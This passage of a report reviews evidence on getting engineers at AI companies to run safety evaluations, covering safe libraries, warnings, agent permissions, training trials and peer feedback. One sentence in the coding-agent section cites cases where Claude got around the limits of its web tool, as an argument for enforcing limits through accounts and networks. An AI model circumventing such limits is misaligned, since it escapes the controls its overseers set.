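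| Level | Measure against a tested model reaching real systems |
|---|---|
| Elimination | Run the test on a machine with no connection to the internet |
| Substitution | Give the model copies of websites instead of the live ones |
| Engineering control | Block all addresses except those on a short list |
| Administrative control | Have the engineer check the network settings before each run |
| Protective equipment (a loose parallel) | Stop the run when a monitor detects an outside connection |

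Measures higher in the ranking depend less on people getting things right every time. If engineers run 500 tests a year and follow the network checklist in 99% of them, about five tests will start without the check. Disconnecting the machine protects all 500, provided nobody reconnects it. The ranking is based mainly on this kind of reasoning and on experience with accidents, not on trials that compared the levels. Relying on a badly configured block can be less safe than relying on a careful engineer, particularly if she trusts the block and stops checking.

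Google has used the same idea against injection flaws, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the program runs it. Programmers are usually told to clean up whatever users type, which fails whenever somebody forgets. Google instead gave its programmers a database library that accepts only commands written in the program's own source code. If a programmer builds a command out of a user's input, the code won't compile. A security reviewer has to approve any exemption for an unusual case.

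Google did something similar with Android by writing more of its new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code as it was. C and C++ allow a program to read or overwrite memory that it shouldn't touch, and attackers exploit such errors. The Rust compiler rejects most code that could do this. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and Google reported in November 2025 that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022.

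Google also reported about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of its C and C++ code, compared with roughly 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The gap is so wide that differences between projects could hardly account for it, although Google hadn't assigned the languages at random and newer projects may have had better programmers or easier tasks. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in code review, and Google had to undo them about a quarter as often. The safer tool saved engineers work, which must have made it easier to introduce.

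These methods prevent only mistakes that software can recognise. Rust, for example, won't stop anyone from storing passwords as plain text. The closest equivalent to Rust for AI developers is a file format for model weights that cannot contain runnable code. Fewer mistakes in evaluations can be prevented this way. Software can check that a test ran on the right version of a model, but it can't guarantee that the test measures the danger that matters.

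### When to show a warning

If a company can't remove a hazard, it may still be able to warn engineers about it at a useful moment. Facebook tried two ways of presenting the results of Infer, a static analyser (a program that looks for bugs in code without running it). At first, Infer checked the whole Android app every night. Its team picked 20 to 30 of the reported bugs and assigned them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none.

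The team then had Infer check each change when a programmer submitted it for review and post its findings as comments beside the code. Developers fixed more than 70% of the reported bugs, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms hadn't changed. They explained that a nightly report forced them to stop working on one problem and recall another, often in code they hadn't written. During review, they were already thinking about the code.

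This was not a controlled experiment, and more than the timing changed. The nightly list included old bugs in code already in use, while the review comments covered only bugs the programmer had just introduced. She had more reason to fix those, and nobody had to work out whose job it was. A company can copy the whole arrangement without knowing which part mattered most. For evaluations, this would mean showing a failed test to the engineer who started the training run, on the page for that run, before she moves on to the next model.

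Speed matters for the same reason. Facebook aimed to have Infer's comments ready within 15 to 20 minutes, because a programmer might finish the review before a slower tool reported. Many safety evaluations take longer. A company could run a short set of tests first and the full suite later, as long as nobody mistakes passing the short set for passing the full suite.

Gorski and colleagues tested a security warning in a randomised experiment with 53 Python developers, who wrote code to create, store and use an encryption key. One group used the ordinary PyCrypto library, and the other used a modified version that printed a warning whenever their program ran with a weak method. The warning showed the line of code, the risk, a secure replacement to copy and a way to turn the message off.

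In the group with the modified library, 50.7% of the solutions were secure, compared with 26.9% in the other group. The effect was clearest where the warning applied. Developers who saw it made 8 of 11 insecure solutions secure, while only 1 of 22 comparable solutions ended up secure in the group without warnings. The odds ratio of 56 is far above any average in the ranking by Albarracín and colleagues, but it is based on 33 solutions.

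The experiment has several limitations. The researchers sent more than 38,000 invitations, so the few developers who took part were probably unusually keen. About 78% of those who started with the modified library dropped out, compared with 55% of those with the ordinary one, so the developers who remained in the two groups may have differed. Annoyance at the warnings doesn't explain the gap, since only five of the dropouts had seen one. The warnings also covered only half of the insecure solutions in the modified-library group. Most importantly for everyday use, each developer was seeing the warning for the first time.

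The designers of such warnings had relied on research with ordinary computer users and on the opinions of security experts. *Listen to Developers* (2020) describes a study in which developers helped to redesign the messages. An AI company could easily do this by asking a few engineers to work with a new warning for a week before everyone gets it.

### Ignored alerts and workarounds

People pay less attention to warnings they see often, particularly if most turn out not to matter. Hospitals call this alert fatigue. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians and found that they were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. The reminders may not have caused the whole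 drop, because visits with many reminders may differ in other ways, such as involving sicker patients.

Overriding a warning is sometimes right. A doctor may dismiss a drug-interaction alert because she knows the patient has taken both drugs together for years. Suppose a dashboard shows an engineer 50 warnings a week, of which one matters. If she dismisses them all unread, she is right 98% of the time and saves hours, but she misses the one that matters.

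Engineers receive such alerts from many systems at once. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers who had hundreds of tasks in their backlogs and could overlook important signals among less urgent ones, or spend hours investigating an alert that turned out to be noise. Adding a safety warning to such a list may reduce the attention engineers give to the warnings already there.

Accuracy alone doesn't get developers to act on warnings. The team behind Infer, one of Facebook's code analysers, believed that fewer than 20% of its nightly reports were false alarms, but developers still ignored them. Facebook's teams therefore came to judge their analysers largely by how often a report led to a code change. An AI company can track the same rate for each of its warnings. If engineers act on a warning only twice in every 100 times it appears, the company should improve or remove it.

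Workarounds can also spread through a team. One engineer copies an old configuration file that leaves out the tests, the file works, and colleagues copy it from her. The company may not notice, because its dashboard still lists the tests as on by default. Hiding the setting would encourage less visible workarounds, so it is usually better to let engineers switch off a test openly, with a record of who did so and a one-line reason. If most engineers cite the same slow test, the company knows what to repair. Where even a few skipped tests would be dangerous, the company needs a gate instead of a default.

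### A story and a toolkit for data scientists

The most direct evidence on people who build machine-learning models comes from a small experiment. For *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 data scientists with at least five years of experience and didn't tell them the study was about responsible practice. Each built two models in sessions of about an hour, at least a day apart. One model predicted who would repay a loan, and the other predicted people's income so that a government could allocate housing aid.

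Everyone did the first task in a plain notebook, a document in which programmers write and run code. For the second task, six people got a notebook that opened with a short story about banks treating women unfairly. The other six got Aequitas, a toolkit that checks a model for bias and displays the results. The researchers watched over a shared screen and counted how many of 12 responsible practices each person carried out, such as exploring the data for different social groups, comparing several models and auditing the predictions for bias.

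| | First task, no intervention | Second task, with intervention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 2.8 practices | 5.7 practices | 2.8 |
| Toolkit | 3.7 practices | 8.2 practices | 4.5 |

Both gains were statistically significant, but they may not be due to the interventions alone. The plain notebook always came first, so participants knew the format by the second session and could work faster. The detailed counts make such a practice effect a serious possibility. In the story group, nobody compared different types of model in the first session, but four out of six did in the second. Comparing models is an ordinary part of good modelling and has no obvious connection with a story about women and loans. If practice alone had added two items to everyone's count, the story's gain would fall to 0.8 and the toolkit's to 2.5.

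The participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Somebody who reads about unfair lending just before building a lending model, while a researcher watches, can easily work out what to check. The effect could be strong in a one-hour session and disappear after a month at work. A third group that used the plain notebook twice would have shown the effect of practice, but not the demand effect.

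The comparison between the toolkit and the story is a little more reliable, since both groups had the same practice. The toolkit group gained 1.7 more practices than the story group, but it had also started higher, and with six people in each group, one or two unusual participants could account for much of the difference. The toolkit also had an advantage in the scoring because one of the 12 practices was auditing the model for bias, which is what Aequitas is for.

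Dong and colleagues also calculated how often each finished model's positive predictions were wrong for the disadvantaged group, and divided this by the figure for the other group, so that a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The average ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.18 with the toolkit. With the story it fell from 2.05 to 1.65, a change that could be due to chance. The participants who had read the story evidently tried harder, but they had no new way to find or correct the bias.

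Participants rated their effort 1.8 points higher on a seven-point scale with the toolkit than in the plain notebook, and one called Aequitas a "forcing function" that made him go back over his model. Dong and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit, because nobody in the study had a deadline or a manager waiting for the model. An AI company could run a better experiment by introducing a tool to randomly chosen teams and leaving the others as they are for a few months.

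### When a coding agent does the work

When an agent writes the code, a person may never see a default or a warning. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Google's Gemini. The tasks involved security problems but didn't mention them. According to the main results, none of the 14 asked for security in their first prompt, though they had just discussed it, but another passage implies that two did.

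Only two of the 14 noticed a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw that the agent's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any concerns remained, and it pointed out a further type of attack. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would notice. We can't conclude much about experience in general from so small a sample, but the result repeats the pattern of the password studies. People who knew about security didn't ask for it and got code that worked but wasn't secure.

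Bappy and colleagues conclude that attention to security moves from writing code to reviewing it. This is risky if reviews are hurried. An engineer also has to notice what is missing from code she didn't write, which is harder than taking care over her own.

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on the code itself in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They asked developers to build a small web application and to pay attention to security. The developers worked without AI, with the free version of Gemini or with the paid version. The researchers analysed results from 159 developers and checked the working solutions for five common weaknesses. The average scores out of five were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. These differences were not statistically significant.

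The results differed greatly between weaknesses. About 40% of the solutions written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19% of those written with it. But about 95% of solutions in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send an unintended request. The developers were using Flask, a web framework that doesn't include protection against this by default. Django, another Python framework, switches it on in new projects. A company that chose Django would probably have prevented many of these flaws, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

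More programming experience was associated with better security, although the paper gives two different odds ratios for this, 1.23 and 1.43. Developers who reported experience in security did no better than the rest. The researchers had to exclude 30 people who hadn't used the tools assigned to them, which may have made the groups less comparable.

Other comparisons of human and AI-assisted code have produced conflicting results. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, Egli and Balebako (2026) attribute this partly to differences in study design, such as giving people and models different instructions. Models also improve quickly, so a vulnerability rate measured with an older model is weak evidence about current agents. The finding that engineers don't ask for security is likely to hold for longer, because it concerns engineers rather than models. A better agent may take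 precautions without being asked, but a company can't assume that the agent has access to the company's own rules about evaluations or weights.

The four levers therefore differ in whether they can affect an agent at all:

| Measure | Effect on the agent | What still depends on the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe library or language | The compiler rejects its unsafe code too | Requesting an exception |
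| Account with limited access | It can't open what the account can't open | Granting it more access |
| Tests that start after training | They run whoever started the training | Reading the scores |
| Warning printed when code runs | It can follow the advice, or silence the message | Finding out that the warning appeared |
| Standing instructions that the agent reads | They can shape everything it does | Writing them and keeping them up to date |
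| Courses, peer comparison, bonuses | None directly | What she asks for and how she checks it |

The order roughly follows the hierarchy of controls. The first three measures work even if an agent has misunderstood its task. Standing instructions are an administrative control, and an agent may overlook or misread them as a person might. The cases where Claude got around the limits of its web tool are a reason to enforce important limits through accounts and networks as well. Agents often work under the engineer's account, with all of her access. Giving each agent a separate account with less access protects the company even when she writes a careless prompt.

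Many agents ask the engineer for approval before running certain commands. This control is weaker than it looks, because each request is another alert. An engineer who has approved 200 harmless commands since Monday will probably approve the next one without reading it. The company could let harmless commands run without approval inside a closed environment, so that she sees a request only when an agent tries to do something unusual, such as copying a large file to another machine.

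Some engineers in the study by Bappy and colleagues had invented their own safeguards. They restricted what an agent could do, wrote templates for their prompts, or asked at the end whether any security problems remained. These safeguards helped when people used them, but neither the engineers' companies nor their tools supported the habits. A company could put the best ones into the standing instructions for every project, so that engineers get the final security check even if they never think to ask for it.

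## Training engineers

Software can start an evaluation and show the score, but an engineer still has to work out whether a bad score means a dangerous model or a broken test. If she can't, a new default won't help, and the company has to teach her.

Companies use the word "training" for three activities that suit different gaps in capability:

| Activity | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | She lacks a fact and would act on it if she had it | The approved store for weights has moved |
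| Practising a skill with feedback | She knows what to do but gets it wrong | She checks a strange score but can't recognise a formatting error |
| Changing how she sees a risk | She can't picture how her own system could do harm | She assumes that a small internal model needs no evaluation |

The company can find out which gap it has by giving a few engineers the task, a working test suite and plenty of time, and watching them. If they do the task correctly, a course would waste their time. If an engineer gets stuck but can continue after learning a single fact, the company can put that fact in a message or, better, in the tool. If an engineer keeps making the same kind of mistake, she needs practice.

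Managers can easily misuse the third activity by talking about risk whenever engineers seem not to care. It suits an engineer who can't see how her model might cause harm. But an engineer who can describe the harm and has a launch on Friday needs more time, and another talk about risk would take up some of the time she has.

Asking engineers how capable they feel is less reliable. In *Building and Validating a Scale for Secure Software Development Self-Efficacy*, Votipka, Abrokwa and Mazurek (2020) developed a questionnaire in which developers rate their confidence in 15 security tasks from 1 to 5. In one sample, developers were fairly sure whom to contact about a vulnerability (4.04 on average) but much less sure that they could design software to contain an attacker (2.65). Such answers can suggest topics for a course, but an engineer who confidently misreads evaluations would get a high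 score.

At the company that tests 40% of its models, for 18 of the 60 missing evaluations, the tests crashed and nobody reran them. Training might help with some of those if the engineers didn't know how to diagnose a crash, but it couldn't help with the 30 that lacked computing time.

### What safety training does in other workplaces

Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012) collected 22 randomised trials for *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*. The trainees included nurses, farmers and office workers, and most courses lasted a single session. The reviewers found strong evidence that training changes behaviour. The median effect was 1.09 standard deviations, which would put the average trained worker ahead of about 86% of untrained ones.

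That figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from 13 measurements in five studies, and six of the 13 come from one Swedish study of office workers, who described their own behaviour in questionnaires. Without those six, the median would be 0.33. But the reviewers still rated the evidence as strong when they counted each study only once. The Swedish "training" was also unusual, because it consisted of feedback on the working conditions in the workers' own offices.

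For injuries, illnesses and symptoms, the median effect was practically zero (-0.04). One trial gave supermarket workers 15 minutes of practice with box cutters and found very little difference in injuries over the next year. Injuries are rare and have many causes, so a trial can easily miss a modest benefit. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a later review, found some evidence of a moderate effect after a longer period, mainly from a study that followed Swedish telephone repair workers for two years. An AI company can likewise find out within months whether engineers diagnose more failed tests, but it may wait years to learn whether this prevents any harm.

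Reviewers also disagree about whether active training works better than lectures and videos. *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) compared methods across 95 studies with 20,991 participants. All the methods improved behaviour, but workers learned more and had fewer accidents when the training involved demonstrations and hands-on practice. These studies were quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers hadn't assigned people at random, so the hands-on courses may have differed from the lectures in length, topic or type of worker.

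Robson and colleagues avoided that problem by using only trials that compared two methods directly. The more active method improved behaviour by a median of just 0.06 standard deviations more than the other. But this result comes from only three trials, each with a single session, and two of those sessions lasted less than an hour. The case for practice therefore rests more on theory than on the trials. It is most convincing for a skill such as reading transcripts, which people can hardly learn from a list of tips.

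### A phishing trial with 19,789 employees

A phishing email tries to trick the reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send fake ones and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues reported a randomised trial of this method in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). UC San Diego Health, a medical centre, divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent everyone one fake email a month for eight months. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, they saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, each of which came in a general version and a version about the email they had just fallen for.

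On average, the trained groups clicked on the fake emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group (odds ratio 0.905). The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with almost 31% for one about holiday policy.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Employees saw a training page only if they clicked on a fake email, and 44% never clicked on one. The 1.7 points therefore measure the programme's effect across the workforce, and someone who reads the material carefully might gain more.

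People who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later tests than people who were given one but didn't finish it. This may be partly because diligent people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues argue that diligence alone can't explain the result, because finishing a page of advice brought no such benefit. However, finishing the exercise meant answering every question, while finishing the page only required scrolling down and pressing a button, so the people who finished the exercise may simply have been more careful.

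The employees also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. A permanent benefit from the course would also produce this pattern, but is unlikely because in earlier studies scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within about five months.

The trial is good evidence about how a compulsory web page affects busy staff, but weaker evidence about teaching engineers to interpret evaluations. Someone who knows all about phishing can still click a link while thinking about a patient, whereas an engineer looking at a strange score knows that she has a problem to solve.

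### Telling developers to follow a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested its influence in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios and asked how they would respond. Telling participants to consider the code made no detectable difference to their answers compared with a control group.

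The experiment measured what people said they would do in imaginary situations. Participants could change their answers without any consequences, so a document that doesn't affect those answers is unlikely to affect what developers do before a deadline. But the code is very general, and many participants may already have known what it recommends. A specific instruction, such as which form to use to report a near miss, could work better because it tells engineers something new.

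*It Will Never Work in Theory (2022)*, a site that summarises software research, notes that participants in the same study who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. The sample was very small, and people who already care about ethics probably read more of these stories.

### Workshops and stories

Longer and more personal training has had more encouraging results, though they were measured less rigorously. In a study published in 2020, Charles Weir and colleagues ran six hours of security workshops over three months at three software companies. They interviewed the teams beforehand, straight afterwards and a year later. The teams reported paying more attention to security and said the improvement had lasted. However, the study had no comparison group and relied on the teams' own accounts.

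Rauf and colleagues cite a long-term study of another organisation, where developers still focused on their daily tasks after security audits and workshops. Their managers treated security as an implicit part of the job but gave them no time for it.

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to reach people who think responsible AI (RAI) has nothing to do with them. They first spent about 22 hours observing a technology company whose governance team provided coaching, templates and training modules. The data scientists mostly ignored these. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the company made her. Another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

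The researchers then used a language model to write what they call sticky stories about surprising and severe harms that the reader's own system could cause. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs learns that one lift is rarely used and keeps postponing its maintenance. Its only user is a disabled employee, and one day the lift traps him for hours.

In the experiment, 29 practitioners listed possible harms from their own projects. They all did the first task without stories. For the second, some got sticky stories and the others got ordinary stories of about the same length.

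| | First task, no stories | Second task, with stories | New categories of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.3 |
| Sticky stories | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.4 |

The sticky group was faster on the first task, which exaggerates its threefold increase in time, but it still spent twice as long as the other group on the second. Participants could ask for extra stories, so some of that time went on reading. The additional categories are better evidence that people thought harder. Five participants who already promoted responsible AI behaved much the same with either kind of story.

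All this happened in a single session, with a researcher listening as participants thought aloud. Two months later, nine people answered a follow-up survey. The six from the sticky group described changes such as stricter data labelling, while none of the other three described a concrete change. Nobody checked these accounts, and people who had changed something were probably more willing to reply.

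The stories seem to have changed how people saw a risk during the session, but there is hardly any evidence about whether they changed people's later work. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, too, a story got data scientists to try harder but gave them no way to fix the bias they found. A dramatic but implausible invented story could also teach engineers to worry about the wrong thing. AI companies now have enough real incidents to use instead.

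### Why practitioners ask for training that trials find useless

Lack of expertise was one of the two most common barriers in the 161 studies of responsible AI work. Yet a code of ethics had no detectable effect, a large anti-phishing programme had a tiny one, and knowledge came near the bottom of the ranking by Albarracín and colleagues. These findings seem to conflict, but the practitioners and the trials could both be right.

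The mismatch between what people lacked and what the trials gave them explains much of the conflict. Practitioners who can't choose between fairness metrics lack a skill. The ethics experiment gave developers general principles, and the phishing programme gave most people a page that they closed within seconds. Neither trial tested several hours of practice on the task that practitioners find hard.

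A missing skill can also be one of several obstacles. For example, a company might have 100 engineers, of whom half can interpret a failed evaluation and a fifth have time to do it. If skill and time are unrelated, ten engineers have both and do the work. A perfect course would raise that number to 20. A survey showing that half the engineers lacked the skill would therefore be consistent with a trial showing that the course gained only 10 percentage points. If only 24% of the engineers finished the course, the gain would be about 2 points. With a perfect course and enough time for everyone, all 100 could do the work.

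Attention can also fail, and more teaching won't fix that. Rauf and colleagues distinguish knowledge from attention and intention, and describe "goal neglect", in which someone understands and remembers a requirement but doesn't act on it.

Some of the demand for training may be misleading, because it is more comfortable to tell an interviewer "we need training" than "my manager would be angry if I delayed the release". This is another reason to watch engineers attempt the task before buying them a course.

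### A one-hour exercise on a failed evaluation

Suppose the company has observed that its engineers often misread strange scores. It should first decide what they will do differently after the exercise. It could describe the new behaviour like this: "When an evaluation gives a failing or unexpected score, including an unexpectedly good one, the engineer responsible for the model reads at least ten transcripts from the run. Before she reruns the test or asks for approval, she records whether the model or the test was at fault, and which transcript shows it."

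The exercise needs three cases, preferably from the company's own records:

- A model's score on a hacking test has fallen from 31% to 2% since the previous version. This looks like good news, but the transcripts show that its tools crashed at the first command, so it never got to try.
- A model has exceeded the limit on a test for harmful advice. The automatic grader has counted refusals as harmful whenever they repeated the question.
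- A model has exceeded the limit because it really did what the test was designed to detect.

The third case is essential. If every case turned out to be a broken test, engineers would learn to explain away bad results.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The instructor describes a score that someone at the company misread, and what it led to |
| 5–20 | Each engineer studies the first case alone and writes down a verdict |
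| 20–30 | The instructor reveals the cause and the line that gave it away, and engineers compare this with their notes |
| 30–45 | They do the other two cases, with feedback after each |
| 45–55 | Each engineer opens a strange score from her own project and writes the record that the company wants |
| 55–60 | The group lists whatever got in the way, such as missing permission to open transcripts |

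Engineers write their verdicts before the discussion so that the quickest person doesn't answer for everyone. Many will ask an AI assistant to summarise the transcripts, as they would at work. The instructor can allow this and include one summary that misses the cause, so that the engineers learn to check summaries. The last five minutes may show that the main problem wasn't skill.

Nobody has tested this exact exercise. It combines the hands-on practice that Burke and colleagues favour with examples from people's own projects, as in the stories experiment. Since quiz scores fade within months, a 15-minute session with a new case every quarter would probably work better than repeating the whole hour once a year.

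To see whether the exercise worked, the company can check whether the share of strange scores with a correct record rose afterwards. A month after the exercise, it can also plant a fault in each of a few test runs, having told engineers that it does this, and count how many they find. Somebody has to remove the planted faults before anyone uses the scores to approve a release.

### When the exercise becomes a certificate

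Training can continue for years after it has stopped teaching anybody anything. Several signs should worry a company:

- Managers report that 98% of engineers have completed the exercise, but nobody knows how many strange scores get a correct diagnosis.
- Engineers finish an online version faster than they could read the transcripts, or have an AI agent click through it for them.
- The cases never change, and everyone gets them right.
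- Records in the evaluation system repeat the same phrase, such as "test error, reran", without naming a transcript.
- Engineers take the course because the annual deadline is near, months before or after they have an evaluation to interpret.
- After each mistake, the company assigns the course again without asking whether the engineer already knew how to do the task.

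## Using peers, managers and feedback

An engineer who has just practised reading transcripts from three failed evaluations may return to a team where nobody else reads them. Whether she keeps reading them depends partly on what her colleagues do, what her manager asks about before a launch, and whether anybody shows her how her work compares.

### What colleagues do and what they approve of

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what they approve of. The two can conflict, as when everyone on a team agrees that evaluations matter but most of them skip the tests in the week before a launch.

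An engineer learns from what her colleagues do. If the experienced people on her team all load weights with the approved tool, she can assume that it works and won't make her the slowest. She can also use what they approve of to predict how they will react, for example whether they will thank her for delaying a release over a strange score or send her a sarcastic message. In the ranking by Albarracín and colleagues, interventions on descriptive norms (what people do) did somewhat better on average than those on injunctive norms (what people approve of).

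*Increasing security sensitivity with social proof* describes an experiment in which 50,000 Facebook users each saw one of eight announcements about security features, such as login alerts. The most effective version simply stated how many of the user's friends used the features, and led 37% more viewers to explore them. The increase is relative, so it may represent few people, and exploring a feature takes less commitment than adopting it.

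Descriptive norms can also discourage a practice. A manager who announces that only 40% of releases have complete evaluations may hope to alarm people, but an engineer who skips evaluations also learns that she is in the majority. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this kind of message in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors steal fossil wood. Visitors stole about 8% of the pieces the researchers had marked when a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, but less than 2% when the sign only asked them not to take any.

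Assal, Morkonda and colleagues interviewed 13 developers for *Software security in practice* (2025). One said that seeing colleagues spend time on security suggests it is worth the time, but that in a company where nobody works on it, "you might not be motivated that much".

The managers who allocate computing time need to know about the 40%. For engineers, another true figure is safer, such as the rate in the best teams or, if there has been one, the rise from 25% to 40% since the spring.

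### What 292 trials of feedback found

Audit and feedback has by far the most evidence of the ways of using peers, nearly all of it from medicine. In *Audit and feedback* (2025), Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues collected 292 randomised trials in which health professionals received measurements of their own practice. The recipients were doctors in about four-fifths of the trials, and the most common targets were prescribing and ordering tests.

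The reviewers compared feedback with no feedback in 177 of the trials, using 558 measures of whether professionals followed a desired practice. Feedback raised the share of cases in which they followed it by 6.2 percentage points on average (odds ratio 1.47), but the median gain was only 2.7 points.

A median is the middle result, so a few very large gains raise the mean but hardly affect the median. If five clinics gain 0, 1, 3, 6 and 21 points, their median gain is 3 and their mean gain is 6.2. The real results were similarly lopsided. On a quarter of the measures, feedback made no difference or made things worse, and on another quarter it produced gains of at least 8.6 points. The median also counts all 558 measures equally, so a trial that reported ten measures counts ten times, whereas the mean gives larger trials more weight and accounts for several measures coming from one trial.

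At the company that tests 40% of its models, the median gain would raise the rate to about 43%, the mean gain to 46% and the odds ratio to 49%. The odds ratio gives the highest forecast probably because many of the trials started from much lower or higher rates, where the same ratio adds fewer percentage points. A company that sends engineers a plain score should expect a rate near 43%.

Even that may be optimistic. More than half of the groups in the trials also received education, and 15% received reminders. Trials with more of these additions tended to have larger effects, so some of the benefit may come from them. The reviewers judged 39% of the studies to have a high risk of bias. The analysis covers trials up to June 2020, and the 2026 edition of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* has the same figures.

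Feedback may work better on a specific mistake than on a total. Xu, Brown and colleagues pooled trials of feedback on antibiotic prescribing in *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*. Feedback reduced total prescribing by 11% and unnecessary prescriptions by 23%, although results varied widely between trials. If doctors had been giving unnecessary antibiotics at 20 of every 100 visits, a 23% fall would leave about 15. An AI company might therefore get better results by telling each engineer about her untested releases than by telling her how many tests she ran.

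### Which kinds of feedback work better

Ivers and colleagues also looked for features that the more successful trials had in common.

| Feature | Link with the size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Low performance at the start | Larger |
| Data about the individual, not the team | Larger |
| Comparison with top performers or a benchmark | Larger |
| Comparison with the average of all peers | No clear link |
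| A local champion whom the recipient knows | Larger |
| Discussion, not just a lecture or a written report | Larger |
| Help with using the feedback | Larger |
| An action plan | Larger |
| Recipients helping to write the plan | No clear link |
| Number of things measured | No clear link |
| Repeated feedback | Smaller |

Some of these links are easy to explain. A doctor who already follows a guideline in 95% of cases can improve by at most five percentage points. A comparison with the average reassures everyone above it, including people who could still do much better. When feedback gives a figure for the whole team, each member can assume that the others are the problem.

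Most of these findings are exploratory, however. Nobody assigned the features to trials at random, so a hospital with a well-liked local champion may also have had managers who cared more about the problem. Direct comparisons within trials support only two conclusions. Feedback works better when it compares people with their peers, and when it makes the most important problems easy to find and act on.

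Repeated feedback was linked to smaller effects, the opposite of what the reviewers expected. People may tire of repeated reports, or researchers may have chosen repetition for the problems that were hardest to change. NHS's *Effect of Antibiotic-Prescribing Feedback to High-Volume Primary Care Physicians* summarises a Canadian trial with 3,465 doctors who prescribed more antibiotics than most. A single letter comparing them with their peers reduced their prescribing by 5%. But this doesn't show that a second letter would have been useless, and monthly emails worked in the best-known trial of peer comparison.

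### An antibiotic trial with three interventions

Antibiotics don't help against colds and most cases of bronchitis, yet doctors often prescribe them. In a trial published in 2016, Meeker and colleagues randomly assigned 47 primary-care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three of these interventions for 18 months:

- Suggested alternatives: when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for such an illness, the software offered other treatments.
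- Written justification: the software asked her to explain the prescription, and her explanation went into the patient's record.
- Peer comparison: a monthly email told her either that she was a "top performer" or that she was not, and compared her rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best clinicians.

The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics at visits where guidelines advised against them. The last column comes from a follow-up during the year after the interventions ended, reported in CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The follow-up used its own statistical model, which is probably why its starting figures differ slightly.

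| | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control | Year after the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | | 14.2% to 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 pp (not significant) | 7.4% to 8.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 pp | 6.1% to 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 pp | 4.8% to 6.3% |

The control group improved by 11 points without any of the three interventions. Its clinicians had taken the same short course on the guidelines as everyone else, and prescribing was already declining. Peer comparison therefore accounts for about 5 points of the 16-point fall in its group. Even the USC Schaeffer Center's news page, *Without a 'Nudge;' Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard*, presents the full 16 points as the difference from the control group, though the university was involved in the trial. An AI company without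 a control group could easily make the same mistake and attribute the whole improvement to its intervention.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a smaller pilot trial of the same three methods. The rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but none of the methods had a significant effect. The pilot may have been too small to detect a difference of 5 percentage points.

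The written justification relied on colleagues' scrutiny as well as the inconvenience of typing. According to *How effective are social norms interventions*, the pilot software warned clinicians that other clinicians could read their explanation. If they left the box empty, the record would state, "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." An AI company could do the same when an engineer asks to release a model without complete tests, and show her reason to everyone who reviews the release.

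A year after the interventions ended, only the peer-comparison group still prescribed significantly less than the control group. The researchers suggest that doctors would quickly have noticed when a software prompt disappeared, and that those in the peer-comparison group may have come to see themselves as careful prescribers. The follow-up can't confirm either explanation. It also doesn't show that the effect of peer comparison lasts longer than the effects of the other two methods, which would require comparing them directly. Gains from feedback often shrink once it stops, as they did in *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*.

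The trial's peer-comparison emails went to individual clinicians, so the trial provides no evidence for a public league table. An outside expert nevertheless told CIDRAP that the effect of peer comparison lasted because "public shaming works".

### How practices spread between developers

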